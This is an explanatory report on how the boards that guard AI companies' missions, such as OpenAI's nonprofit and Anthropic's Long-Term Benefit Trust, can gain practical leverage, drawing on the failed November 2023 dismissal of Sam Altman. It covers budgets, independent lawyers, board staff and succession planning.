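# Measures to give the boards that guard AI companies' missions leverage of their own

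## What these boards control, and how OpenAI's board lost in November 2023

Some of the companies that build the most capable AI systems answer to a body whose legal duty is to a public mission. Such a mission-guarding board may be a board of directors or a trust, and it either controls the company or elects directors to it. A nonprofit controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. A trust elects a majority of the directors of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Both arrangements are meant to give people without a financial stake power over the business in case profit and the public interest conflict.

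In November 2023 OpenAI's board used that power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. It had every legal right to do so, but within five days it had agreed to take him back. The episode raised the question of what such a board needs, besides its legal powers, for a decision to hold. Possible answers include money, lawyers and staff of its own, information that does not pass through management, and a successor ready to take over.

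### Boards, nonprofits, public benefit corporations and purpose trusts

A board of directors chooses and oversees a company's chief executive, who runs the business from day to day and hires and manages everyone else. As Anthropic explains in its account of its own trust, stockholders in an ordinary company elect the directors and can remove or sue them, and directors often receive part of their pay in shares. These arrangements push directors toward the stockholders' financial interests.

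A nonprofit corporation has a board but no owners. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, set out the standard view in May 2026 as a paid expert for Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI who had sued it for abandoning its charitable mission. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reported his testimony: directors of a nonprofit owe care, loyalty and fidelity to the mission, and a board that finds its chief executive is not advancing the mission may properly discharge him. A nonprofit can also control a for-profit company. Its directors then sit above a business whose investors cannot vote them out, and that was OpenAI's position in 2023. (The court later dismissed Musk's claims, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported, but the case put much of the inside record of that November into public view.)

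A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh stockholders' returns alongside a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. The form legally allows directors to turn down profit, but the public can't make them do so, because stockholders alone still hold the rights to elect, remove and sue directors. Anthropic cites this weakness as its reason for adding a trust.

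In an ordinary trust, trustees look after property for the benefit of particular people. A purpose trust, which Delaware law allows, serves a purpose instead. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman describe how they used this form as Anthropic's outside counsel. Because a purpose trust has no beneficiary who can sue a negligent trustee, someone else needs that right. The trust agreement gives it to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough of the equity for long enough, though these are largely the parties the trust exists to check.

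### How OpenAI and Anthropic are overseen now

Since October 2025 OpenAI's nonprofit has been called the OpenAI Foundation, and the business below it is a PBC, OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints all of the Group's directors and can replace them at any time. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the Group's equity, then worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft held roughly 27%. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can require safety measures, up to and including a halt to a release. The restructuring agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware confirmed this power. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported that the Group's directors may not consider stockholders' financial interests at all when deciding safety questions. But there is little separation between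 the two boards, because nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the Group's board. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, whose appointment the Foundation announced in September 2026. Both attend the Group's meetings as non-voting observers. Accounts of the Foundation's power to remove the Group's directors differ. Delaware's attorney general described the power as the Foundation's alone, while Not For Private Gain, a group critical of the restructuring, reads the final terms as giving the Foundation the sole right to appoint directors but only a non-exclusive right to remove them.

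Anthropic is a single PBC, and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), chooses most of its board. The trust has places for five trustees, who have no financial interest in the company, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Its power comes from a special class of shares, one of five classes of common stock that Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The trust could at first elect one of five directors, and its share of the seats grew as time passed and the company raised money. It now appoints and removes four of seven, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, while the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters and so control the other three seats. Anthropic has announced that the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the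 drug company Novartis. The trustees choose most of the directors who could hire the chief executive or rule on releases, but do neither themselves. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, and Stokel-Walker found that the prospectus for the offering does not make clear who has the final say over releasing a dangerous model.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

In the autumn of 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members. Three were Altman, Greg Brockman, who was the company's president and the board's chair, and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The other three were independent directors without equity in the company: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a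 year, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from his October 2025 testimony in Musk's suit. He thought it unfeasible until a series of departures left a board whose majority was, in his words, "not obviously friendly with Sam".

Toner gave her account of the reasons in The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). She said Altman had not told the board in advance about the launch of ChatGPT, had not disclosed that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and had more than once given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. After she co-wrote a paper that seemed critical of OpenAI, she said, he lied to other directors in an effort to push her off the board. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds a specific case. Altman told the board that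 a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three contested enhancements to GPT-4, and Toner later learned that it had approved one. (Altman has said that he did not benefit from the fund.)

According to Toner, long-standing distrust turned into a decision because of a series of conversations in October 2023, in which two executives told directors that they did not trust Altman to lead the company and backed this up with screenshots. The independent directors asked Sutskever to collect such material, and he sent them a 52-page memo. Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

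On Thursday, November 16, the four directors who took part, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, signed a document dismissing Altman and naming Murati interim chief executive, according to trial exhibits reported in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026). OpenAI announced the dismissal on Friday, giving as the reason that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but offering no examples (OpenAI, 2023). The announcement also removed Brockman as chair but kept him as president, and he quit that day. Three more people left within hours, including the research director, Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

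McCauley testified that over the weekend the directors heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees about an "evil coup". The board was meanwhile talking to several parties. Altman complained in a text message to Murati that directors had been saying all weekend that they wanted him back. Sutskever testified about a call with Anthropic's leaders to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over the running of OpenAI; practical obstacles quickly ended the idea. He recalled that the other directors were receptive and that Toner was the most supportive. Toner has publicly denied this, and denied arranging the call, the Marketing AI Institute reported.

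By Sunday, November 19, Murati was working for Altman's return. The board replaced her that night with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch, and issued a statement standing by its decision to fire Altman.

Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and helped supply its computing power, then announced a new subsidiary under Altman and Brockman, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to hire every OpenAI employee. On Monday a letter to the board circulated among the staff. According to Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, it said the signatories would leave for Microsoft "imminently" unless all the directors resigned, appointed two new lead independent directors and reinstated Altman and Brockman. By the end of that day 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands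 firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The Associated Press, in a report that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) carried, could not confirm that every signature came from an employee, but no account disputes that the great majority signed. Murati's name was first on the list. Sutskever, who had signed the dismissal four days earlier, also signed the letter and publicly regretted his part in the board's action.

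Many of the signatories also had money at stake. A tender offer was pending, in which employees could sell their shares for cash, and Toner said some of them were about to make a lot of money from it.

D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner held out through Monday. Early on Wednesday, November 22, the company announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive under a new initial board of three: Bret Taylor as chair, the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, and Brockman came back as president but not as a director. According to messages to staff that OpenAI published a week later, when Altman formally returned, Microsoft would get a non-voting observer on the board and an independent committee would oversee a review of the events. The law firm WilmerHale carried out the review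 and attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. Besides making the job offers, Nadella was instrumental in both the reinstatement and the choice of the new board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, which covered his testimony.

### Formal control, practical leverage and fallbacks

Formal control is the legal right to make decisions such as electing directors, dismissing a chief executive or stopping a release. Practical leverage is the ability to make a decision hold when those who must carry it out or pay for it resist. OpenAI's directors had formal control throughout the crisis. Nobody voted them out. A nonprofit has no stockholders who could have done so, the staff letter could only demand resignations, and even after Sutskever changed sides, the other three directors outnumbered him. He answered yes under oath when asked whether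 the board had eventually agreed to resign and restore Altman. Rules that make directors harder to remove would therefore have changed nothing that week.

The directors gave way because of what each side would be left with if they reached no agreement. The better a party's fallback, the stronger its bargaining position. An employee who resigned alone on Friday would have given up her job, her colleagues and probably the share sale. By Monday she could leave with nearly everyone she worked with, for a job that Microsoft had promised, under the same chief executive. That offer only had to be better than staying at an OpenAI that Altman and most of the staff had left, where the shares might find no buyer. Either outcome was acceptable to Microsoft too. It held 49% of the for-profit company and a license to its technology (Crouse, 2023, *Sam Altman Officially Returns to OpenAI as CEO With New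 Board*), and if the talks failed, it stood to gain the people who had built that technology.

If the board had held out, it would have controlled a company with almost no staff. Noam Brown, one of the researchers who signed the letter, wrote that there would be "no OpenAI left to govern". Toner tried to weaken this threat. When executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would betray the mission, she replied that letting it happen could be consistent with the mission. Her reasoning was sound up to a point, because a charity for the benefit of humanity has no duty to preserve a particular business, and a board that can bear to lose the company is hard to threaten with its loss. But Sutskever, asked about the remark in his deposition, said that his answer at that moment was "definitely 'No'", and the staff letter quoted the remark as proof that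 the directors were unfit. Losing the company also wouldn't have stopped the staff from building AI, since they were going to continue at Microsoft, where the nonprofit's board would have had no say over them.

Nobody knows how many employees would have left. Altman claimed in a message to staff that OpenAI did not lose a single employee, so the threat was never tested. Murati said in June 2026 that the company would probably have fallen apart had she not acted, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report of her remarks at a Bloomberg conference. She has an obvious interest in that reading. Toner maintains that employees heard early on of only two options, Altman's immediate return with a board of his choosing or the destruction of the company, and that some signed out of fear that he would retaliate if he won. She rightly points out that the actual settlement was neither.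 The letter had demanded that every director resign, but D'Angelo stayed, Altman did not immediately regain his board seat, and he had to accept a review. No new board could lawfully take over without the directors' signatures, so they could negotiate terms for giving up control, though they could not keep Altman out.

It is harder to say how much better a well-prepared board would have done. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience "in board matters". If he is right, much of the defeat came from mistakes that money and planning can prevent. But the job offers and the share sale were not the board's mistakes, and a flawless announcement would not have removed either. The evidence partly supports both explanations, and preparation alone could close some of the gaps below more fully than others.

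### What the board lacked

The directors appear to have had no staff of their own who could check what they were told. Toner described the chief executive as the board's main source of information about the company, which left the board badly placed once he was the subject of the inquiry. Sutskever's memo named people whom the directors might want to question. Asked about several of them, he testified that he had not spoken to any, that doing so had not occurred to him, and that he did not recall discussing it with the other directors. He also conceded that he had thought he knew the facts behind one of the memo's central charges, about the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, but in hindsight did not. The proposed remedies are a small staff that reports only to the board and a standing right for directors to contact employees and see documents without going through management.

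Toner said that the directors told almost no one except their legal team about their plan in advance. They seem to have been less ready for the legal pressure that came afterwards. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reports Toner's account that a company lawyer told her she would breach her fiduciary duties, the obligations of care and loyalty that directors owe, if she did not resign at once. She regarded this as intimidation. A board under that kind of pressure needs an answer within hours from counsel who owes nothing to management, so it needs a budget that management cannot withhold and a law firm engaged before any dispute begins.

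The board also had little evidence that it could publish. Its announcement accused Altman of a lack of candor but gave no details. Shear, the board's own choice of chief executive, threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, another DeepLearning.AI article. Much of the board's information came in confidence from executives who, according to Toner, had been uncomfortable about speaking up. Sutskever had sent his memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. Yet two of the examples that Toner gave six months later, the ChatGPT launch and the startup fund, apparently would not have exposed any informant. They probably would not have swayed a staff that was about to lose its chief executive and perhaps its share sale, but they would have given Shear and Microsoft evidence to consider. Regular access to company records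 would let a board build a case on documents, and a removal plan can include a statement of reasons that lawyers have cleared beforehand.

The directors relied on Murati to succeed Altman, since her own complaints had helped persuade them to remove him. They mistook her private criticism of him for a willingness to replace him in public. Toner testified that Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could legitimize the decision, and that she showed no interest in telling her team how much her own information had contributed to it. Murati "didn't realize that she was the wind", Toner said. Shear, who replaced her, came from outside the company and had two days in the job. The directors had also not gauged the mood below the executive level, and Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. They consulted so few people because they were sure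 that Altman would do everything in his power to stop them if he learned of the plan. An emergency successor, a person who has agreed in advance to run the company at once if the chief executive leaves or is removed, is meant to ease this conflict between secrecy and preparation. A board that names one routinely, years before any dispute, does not reveal a plan to remove the chief executive.

Last, the board had no agreements with the outside parties on whom the company depended. Microsoft first said, in a statement O'Brien (2023) quoted on the Friday, that it remained committed to Murati and her team. Three days later it was offering jobs to all of them, and evidently no contract prevented this. Several measures address this gap. Partners could agree not to hire staff or cut off computing power for a set period after a board decision. Employee share sales could run on terms that do not depend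 on who is chief executive. The mission-guarding board could itself hold computing power, intellectual property or the model weights (the trained parameters that make up an AI system), so that a departing team could not count on having them. Of everything the board lacked, it was least able to secure these agreements by itself, because a budget or a succession plan needs only the company's consent, whereas Microsoft would have had to agree in advance to give up the option of hiring OpenAI's staff, which served it well that Monday.

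## Budgets and lawyers that management cannot withhold

OpenAI's nonprofit had plenty of money when its board dismissed Altman. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 shows that it began that year, six weeks after the crisis, with $20.7 million in cash, enough to pay a large law firm for many months. But the return lists Altman as the nonprofit's principal officer and the keeper of its books. The figures also suggest the money played little part in the dispute. Apart from grants, the nonprofit spent $225,134 in 2023. For 2024, it reported no legal fees and paid no outside contractor more than $100,000. Other OpenAI companies presumably paid for most of the legal work the crisis caused.

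The size of a board's budget matters less than who can release the money and whether payments continue after the board and management fall out.

### Where each source of money can fail

Most boards are funded through an annual budget that management drafts and the board approves, and the finance department pays the board's bills along with everyone else's. A chief executive can obstruct the board without openly refusing to pay, by having finance staff query invoices or pay them late. Itemized legal bills also show finance staff what the board is looking into. A board with formal control can order the company to pay, but it depends on employees to carry out the order, and they may side with the chief executive, as OpenAI's employees did.

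A contract can oblige the company to pay the board's budget. If the company withholds the money, the board can sue, though a court is unlikely to rule within the five days that the OpenAI crisis lasted. The right is most useful if the company pays in advance, for instance by keeping a full year's budget in a bank account that only the board's own officers can draw on. The contract should also let the board choose its outside advisers and require the company to keep paying while the two sides argue over whether an expense was reasonable.

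Once the company has given the board an endowment, management can't take the money back. But the endowment will eventually run out unless its investments earn enough to cover the board's costs, and the board will then need another gift. If the endowment consists of shares in the company that the board oversees, it produces cash only when the company's directors declare a dividend or the holder finds a buyer for the shares.

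### Audit committees and Meta's Oversight Board

US law already gives the audit committee of a listed company, the directors who oversee its accounts and outside auditor, a right to money that management cannot refuse. The right comes from Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. All members of the committee must be independent, and none may accept consulting or advisory fees from the company. The committee may hire the lawyers and other advisers it thinks necessary for its duties, and the company must provide "appropriate funding, as determined by the audit committee", to pay them.

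The chief executive has no say in whether the audit committee needs a lawyer, which one it picks or what a fair fee is. A company that breaks this rule can lose its stock exchange listing, which would hurt both its managers and its investors. In 2010, Congress gave similar powers to the committees that set executives' pay.

Section 301, however, covers only the audit committees of listed companies, so it does not protect mission-guarding boards. Anthropic's audit committee has had these powers since the company went public, but the LTBT's trustees do not have them, because they are not a committee of Anthropic's board. If OpenAI Group goes public, its audit committee will have the powers too, but the OpenAI Foundation's board and the SSC will not. Either company could still copy the section's wording into its charter or into a contract with the body that oversees it. The threat of delisting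 would not apply to the copied terms, so they would need another means of enforcement.

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, set up an endowment for its Oversight Board, which rules on disputed decisions to remove or keep posts. In 2019 Meta committed $130 million to an irrevocable trust, whose trustees pay for the board's members and staff through a separate company. Meta expected the money to last about six years, and it added $150 million in July 2022. Because Meta cannot take the money back, its executives cannot punish an unwelcome ruling by cutting that year's budget.

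Management can still decline to refill the trust. The Oversight Board cut jobs in 2024, and in April 2025 a board spokesperson said that Meta had committed at least $35 million a year through 2027. The board's members know when that commitment ends and that Meta decides whether to renew it. A trust would avoid this problem only if its investment returns covered the body's costs. If investments yield 4% a year after inflation, a body that costs $35 million a year needs about $875 million. That is more than three times what Meta contributed in 2019 and 2022 combined, but a company the size of Meta or OpenAI could afford it.

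### OpenAI's Support and Services Agreement

The restructuring of October 2025 gave OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, a contractual right that resembles section 301 in one respect. The Foundation's memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025) provides for a Support and Services Agreement, which requires OpenAI Group to supply, without charge, the people and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. These include research, intellectual property, AI models, operational support and the Group's own employees. If the two sides can't agree on what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. The Group cannot end the agreement without the Foundation's written consent.

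The terms are generous, but they mainly entitle the Foundation to things the Group already has. "Resources" might include cash for an outside law firm, but the memorandum mentions neither cash nor outside advisers. If the Foundation asked for legal help, it could be given Group lawyers, whose careers depend on the management they would be advising against. The attorney general secured a much clearer right for his own office. He may hire outside experts to review certain major transactions, such as a change of control of the Group, and the Foundation must reimburse the reasonable cost.

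The contract is also hard to enforce because nearly the same people sit on both sides of it. If the Group resisted, the Foundation's directors would have to press a demand on a board where most of them also sit. They may never make the demand. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in Musk's suit that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the Group is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Directors who see the division of work that way will ask for help with grants, not with oversight. The attorney general could go to court over a breach of the memorandum, but his office would first have to learn that the Group had refused a request.

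OpenAI has not published the agreement. Not For Private Gain rated the Group "potentially noncompliant" with this part of the memorandum in September 2026, mainly because the Foundation had no chief executive and no visible staff for oversight. This is fair evidence that the Foundation lacks resources, but weaker evidence of a breach, since outsiders don't know what the Foundation has requested. No open conflict has tested the agreement either. Kolter testified that the SSC had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no pushback.

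### What the Foundation's shares would fetch in a dispute

The Foundation could in principle do without the Group's help, because it owns a large part of the Group. Taylor (2025) wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources". At the end of 2025 the Foundation valued its shares at $140.2 billion, up from about $130 billion at the restructuring, and its rights to further shares at $26.8 billion, according to a New York Times article excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It had begun 2025 with about $14 million on hand.

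Not For Private Gain estimates that the OpenAI Foundation's shares were worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, based on a March 2026 financing in which OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. A 26% stake would have been worth $221.5 billion at that valuation. But if OpenAI issued new shares for all of the money, the Foundation's stake fell to 22.3% of the company, even though its value on paper rose to about $190 billion.

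Very little of this was cash. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) pointed out that most of the value existed on paper, and that no rule forces the Foundation to convert it to cash. US law requires private foundations to pay out 5% of their assets each year, which would be $9.5 billion on a $190 billion stake, but the OpenAI Foundation is exempt because, despite its name, it is legally a public charity. It still approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million dollars in the eight months to December 2026, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the same tax filing. That money cannot have come from the $14 million. If the Foundation raised it by selling shares, it can do so again, but if the Group donated it, management could stop the next payment.

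Dividends are a remote prospect. OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.92 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025, according to leaked audited accounts that The Deep Dive (2026) described. Dividends would also be an expensive way to fund a board, because the Group would have to pay all its common stockholders at the same rate. Since the Foundation's stake is 22.3%, the Group would have to distribute about $4.50 for each dollar the Foundation received.

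That leaves selling shares, which is slow while the company is private. OpenAI (2025) warned in July that nobody may sell its equity or pledge it as security for a loan without the company's written consent, and that any transfer without consent is void. The warning predates the restructuring, which may have given the Foundation better terms. Even so, a buyer would want current accounts and forecasts, which management prepares, and would have to price in the chance that the staff were about to leave. In a crisis as short as the one in November 2023, the Foundation probably couldn't sell any shares.

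A stock market listing would make it easier for the Foundation to sell shares when no dispute is expected. Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) reported that OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 to go public. Under US securities rules, a controlling stockholder can generally sell up to 1% of a listed company's shares every three months without registering the sale. At the March valuation, that would be about $8.5 billion. But the banks that run a public offering usually bar existing holders from selling for the first six months or so. More important, a stockholder may not trade on material information that the public lacks, such as a plan to dismiss the chief executive, so the Foundation would have to stop selling when it began to prepare for a dispute. It could avoid this problem by adopting, while it had no such information, a standing plan to sell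 a fixed number of shares on fixed dates.

A dispute would also change the value of the shares. If a threatened walkout cut the Group's value by 90%, the Foundation's stake would still be worth some $19 billion, far more than it could spend on lawyers, provided it could find a buyer. But the Foundation would have lost about $170 billion in charitable assets. Toner's argument that letting OpenAI fail could be consistent with the mission would be harder to make now that the Foundation's grants for medical research and other causes depend on the share price. The stake therefore gives management and investors something to threaten and weakens the Foundation's fallback.

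The Foundation's financial stake in the Group may also affect decisions well before any dispute. The Foundation holds a warrant, a right to receive additional shares, that pays off if the Group's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) warned that this could lead the SSC to favor speed when it decides whether a model is safe to release. Taylor, quoted in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, presented the link between the company's success and the charity's wealth as an advantage. He is right about grantmaking, but a committee that may have to stop a release needs to be able to ignore the share price.

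Critics in the coalition Eyes on OpenAI want the Foundation to diversify, mainly in case AI valuations collapse. Diversifying would also help with oversight. The Foundation could sell ordinary shares without losing its right to appoint the Group's directors, because that right comes from its Class N shares. Other stockholders can remove a limited number of directors by a two-thirds vote, and the Foundation's ordinary shares help it block such removals, but a small sale would hardly affect this. Selling $875 million of shares, less than half of 1% of the stake, could support a body costing $35 million a year forever.

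The Foundation therefore needs to prepare by setting aside a cash reserve, outside the Group's accounts, that its own officers can spend. Inside Philanthropy reported that the Foundation has hired a chief financial officer, Robert Kaiden, so someone other than Altman can presumably now manage its money. But no reserve could keep the Group running without its investors. Selling a tenth of the Foundation's stake would raise about $19 billion, less than the Group's operating loss for 2025.

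### Whose lawyer is it?

A company can pay for a lawyer without being that lawyer's client. Under Section 301, the company pays the bill while the audit committee gives the instructions. The professional rules in most US states say that a lawyer who works for a company represents the company as a legal entity, not its chief executive or individual directors. The board, as the company's highest authority, in principle has the last word on what the lawyer should do, but the general counsel, the company's chief lawyer, usually reports to the chief executive and works with management every day.

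The company lawyer who told Toner in 2023 that she would breach her duties unless she resigned therefore did not represent her. She needed her own lawyer to tell her whether the claim was true. The claim was at least doubtful, because a director does not ordinarily break the law by refusing to resign if she believes in good faith that staying serves the mission.

Sharing an outside firm is risky for similar reasons. The firm may hope for future work from management, which gives out far more work than the board does. When it advises both on the same matter, it generally cannot keep one client's relevant secrets from the other. If the board and management fall out, neither can usually claim confidentiality against the other for what they told the firm together. The firm will often have to drop both clients, so the board could lose its lawyers when it most needs them.

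The problem is harder for directors who sit on two boards. The leading Delaware case is *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983). A company called Signal owned just over half of UOP and wanted to buy the rest. Two Signal officers who were also UOP directors used UOP's information to prepare a study for Signal, which found that any price up to $24 a share would be a good investment. Signal paid $21, and UOP's other directors never saw the study. The Delaware Supreme Court held that directors of two companies owe their full duty to each, and that the law offers no safe harbor for divided loyalties.

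Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the Group's board. Their two roles should not conflict on safety and security questions, because the Group's directors may consider only the mission on those questions. The roles can conflict on other matters. For example, the Foundation may want the Group to pay for something, object to a financing that dilutes its stake, or wish to sell shares at a bad time for the Group. A lawyer for the Group can advise the directors on what they owe the Group, but they need someone else to advise them on what they owe the Foundation. The restructuring agreements address this mainly through annual training on the directors' duties to each board. The California Attorney General agreed that outside counsel and the Group's own chief compliance officer could provide that training.

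Companies usually handle such conflicts with a special committee. The board passes a resolution that names directors without a stake in the matter, defines the question before them, and gives them the power to say no and to hire lawyers and bankers at the company's expense. The committee should interview firms itself, ask what work they have done for management, and sign an engagement letter that names the committee as the client. Delaware courts look closely at these steps. In *Kahn v. Tremont* (1997), the state's supreme court refused to treat a special committee as independent, partly because its financial adviser had done lucrative business with the controlling stockholder's companies and the company's general counsel had recommended its lawyer.

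At the OpenAI Foundation, Kolter and Christiano, who do not sit on the Group's board, are the obvious members of such a committee. The other directors would have to vote to create it, which they would find easier as a routine measure, with a budget and a law firm already in place, than during an argument about their own conduct.

It is not publicly known whether the Foundation now has its own lawyers, and Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI in September 2026 to disclose this. The record of the restructuring offers only hints. Delaware's attorney general, who legally represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, hired independent counsel and the investment bank Moelis to examine the deal, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI has said that independent financial advisers assisted the Foundation's directors, but its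 account of the deal does not mention separate lawyers. A deputy general counsel of OpenAI OpCo, the operating company, signed the California memorandum on the nonprofit's behalf. That would be an odd choice of signatory for a nonprofit that wanted to show its independence from the business, but it proves little, because related companies often share signatories and another firm may have advised the nonprofit in private.

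Directors also need protection for themselves, because the people they anger may sue them, and an unprotected director has a personal reason to settle with hostile investors. Delaware allows a company to pay a director's legal costs as they arise, and many companies promise in their bylaws to do so. In *Schoon v. Troy* (2008), a Delaware court let a company withdraw that promise from a former director by amending its bylaws before anyone had sued him. The state legislature responded in 2009 with a rule that such an amendment generally can't remove protection for things a director has already done. A separate contract with each director is safer still, and so is insurance that continues for several years after a director leaves.

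### Who commissioned the WilmerHale review

The inquiry into Altman's dismissal shows how much it matters who hires the lawyers. Altman had accepted a review as a condition of his return, and the new board set up a special committee to run it. The committee's members, the two new directors Taylor and Summers, hired WilmerHale. Toner and McCauley were no longer directors and could take part only as witnesses.

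WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents before OpenAI announced the results on March 8, 2024. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also criticized the directors for acting on a short timetable, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. The same day, the board declared its full confidence in him and restored him to his board seat.

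These findings are less favorable to Altman than the announcement made them seem. A board may dismiss a chief executive whose conduct does not *require* dismissal, and boards often do. Readers could not judge the conduct itself, because OpenAI published only its summary of the report. That May, Toner and McCauley complained in The Economist that the company had given few specifics and had not released the report to employees, the press or the public. Much of the detail emerged only later, through Musk's lawsuit.

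The special committee had defensible reasons for keeping the findings private. Witnesses may speak more freely in confidence, and publishing a law firm's advice can waive the client's right to keep related material out of court. Musk had sued OpenAI just over a week before the announcement. But the decision belonged to the client, a committee of the board that had just taken Altman back. If the old directors had commissioned the same firm in October 2023, they would have had its evidence before they acted and could have decided what to publish. But Altman would have been more likely to hear of the investigation, since dozens of interviews are hard to keep secret.

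Before an inquiry starts, the parties can agree in the engagement letter that the law firm will write any public summary itself and keep its account of the facts separate from its legal advice, so that the client can release one without the other. The letter can also provide for a copy to go to an outside authority such as the state attorney general, who already supervises charities. OpenAI's departing directors could have asked for such terms when they negotiated their exit in November 2023. They obtained a review, but evidently no promise that anyone outside the new board could read it.

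## Staff who work for the board

The lawyers a board hires for an inquiry leave when it is over, but overseeing the release of AI models is ongoing work. Most of the directors who do it have full-time jobs elsewhere. Between board meetings, the company's employees test the models, look into accidents and decide what to tell the board.

Directors can end up poorly informed even if nobody deceives them. A team that has run hundreds of tests on a model has to pick a few for the board paper. Managers edit the draft, and the executives who present it hope to release the model on a certain date. Directors can ask for more only if they notice that something is missing. When Altman reportedly overstated how many GPT-4 enhancements a joint safety committee had approved, an employee of the board with access to that committee's records could have checked the claim the same day.

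Such an employee would read the full results of evaluations, the tests of what a model can do and how it behaves, and would follow incidents from the first report to the repair. She would also question the company's safety case, its structured argument that a model is safe enough for a particular use. Much of the work would be dull. For example, OpenAI promised to review its Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding whether a model is safe to release, at least once a year. Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that OpenAI had not updated the framework for 17 months. The framework still did not mention the SSC's power to stop a release. OpenAI had also classed its Astra model as having critical cyber capabilities before the framework set out any safeguards for that level. A board employee with a list of the company's promises and their due dates would have caught all of this.

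Staff can also draft alternatives. A board that can only approve or refuse a release will usually approve, because refusing causes conflict. If its staff have worked out that three more weeks and two specific repairs would remove most of the risk, the board can ask for those instead, and the company's employees are more likely to accept them. Even questions can delay a release. Kolter testified that, apart from the SSC's two formal requests for delay, its requests for information or more data had held up models many other times.

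### Who hires, pays, promotes and dismisses them

The most independent design is a separate office. At OpenAI, the Foundation would employ the office's staff and pay them from its own reserve. The SSC would choose the head, who would hire the others, and only the SSC could dismiss the head. Promotion is harder to arrange, because a small office has few senior posts and its staff will probably look for their next job at an AI company, perhaps the one they have been reviewing.

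The International Monetary Fund dealt with this problem when it designed its Independent Evaluation Office, which reviews the Fund's work for its executive board. The board appoints the office's director for a single six-year term, after which the director can't join the Fund's regular staff. Most of the office's full-time staff must come from outside the Fund. But staff in a separate office miss the meetings and casual conversations where employees first mention problems.

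Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed a design closer to the company in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024). Internal auditors are employees who check whether the company's risk management is adequate and works in practice. In the standard model, the teams that build and run the products manage their own risks, specialist risk teams support and challenge them, and internal auditors check both and report to the board. Schuett argues that auditors would give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and give whistleblowers someone to approach. He concedes that auditors slow work down, that senior management can capture them, and that their value depends on their ability to spot bad practice.

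Under the profession's standards, the board approves the appointment, pay and removal of the chief auditor. Junior auditors have weaker protection. The company pays them, possibly in shares, and many hope to move into management. Auditors are better at establishing whether a company followed its procedures than at judging whether a model should be released. OpenAI would also have to decide whether its auditors answer to the Group's audit committee or to the SSC. If they report only to the Group, the SSC will get their findings secondhand.

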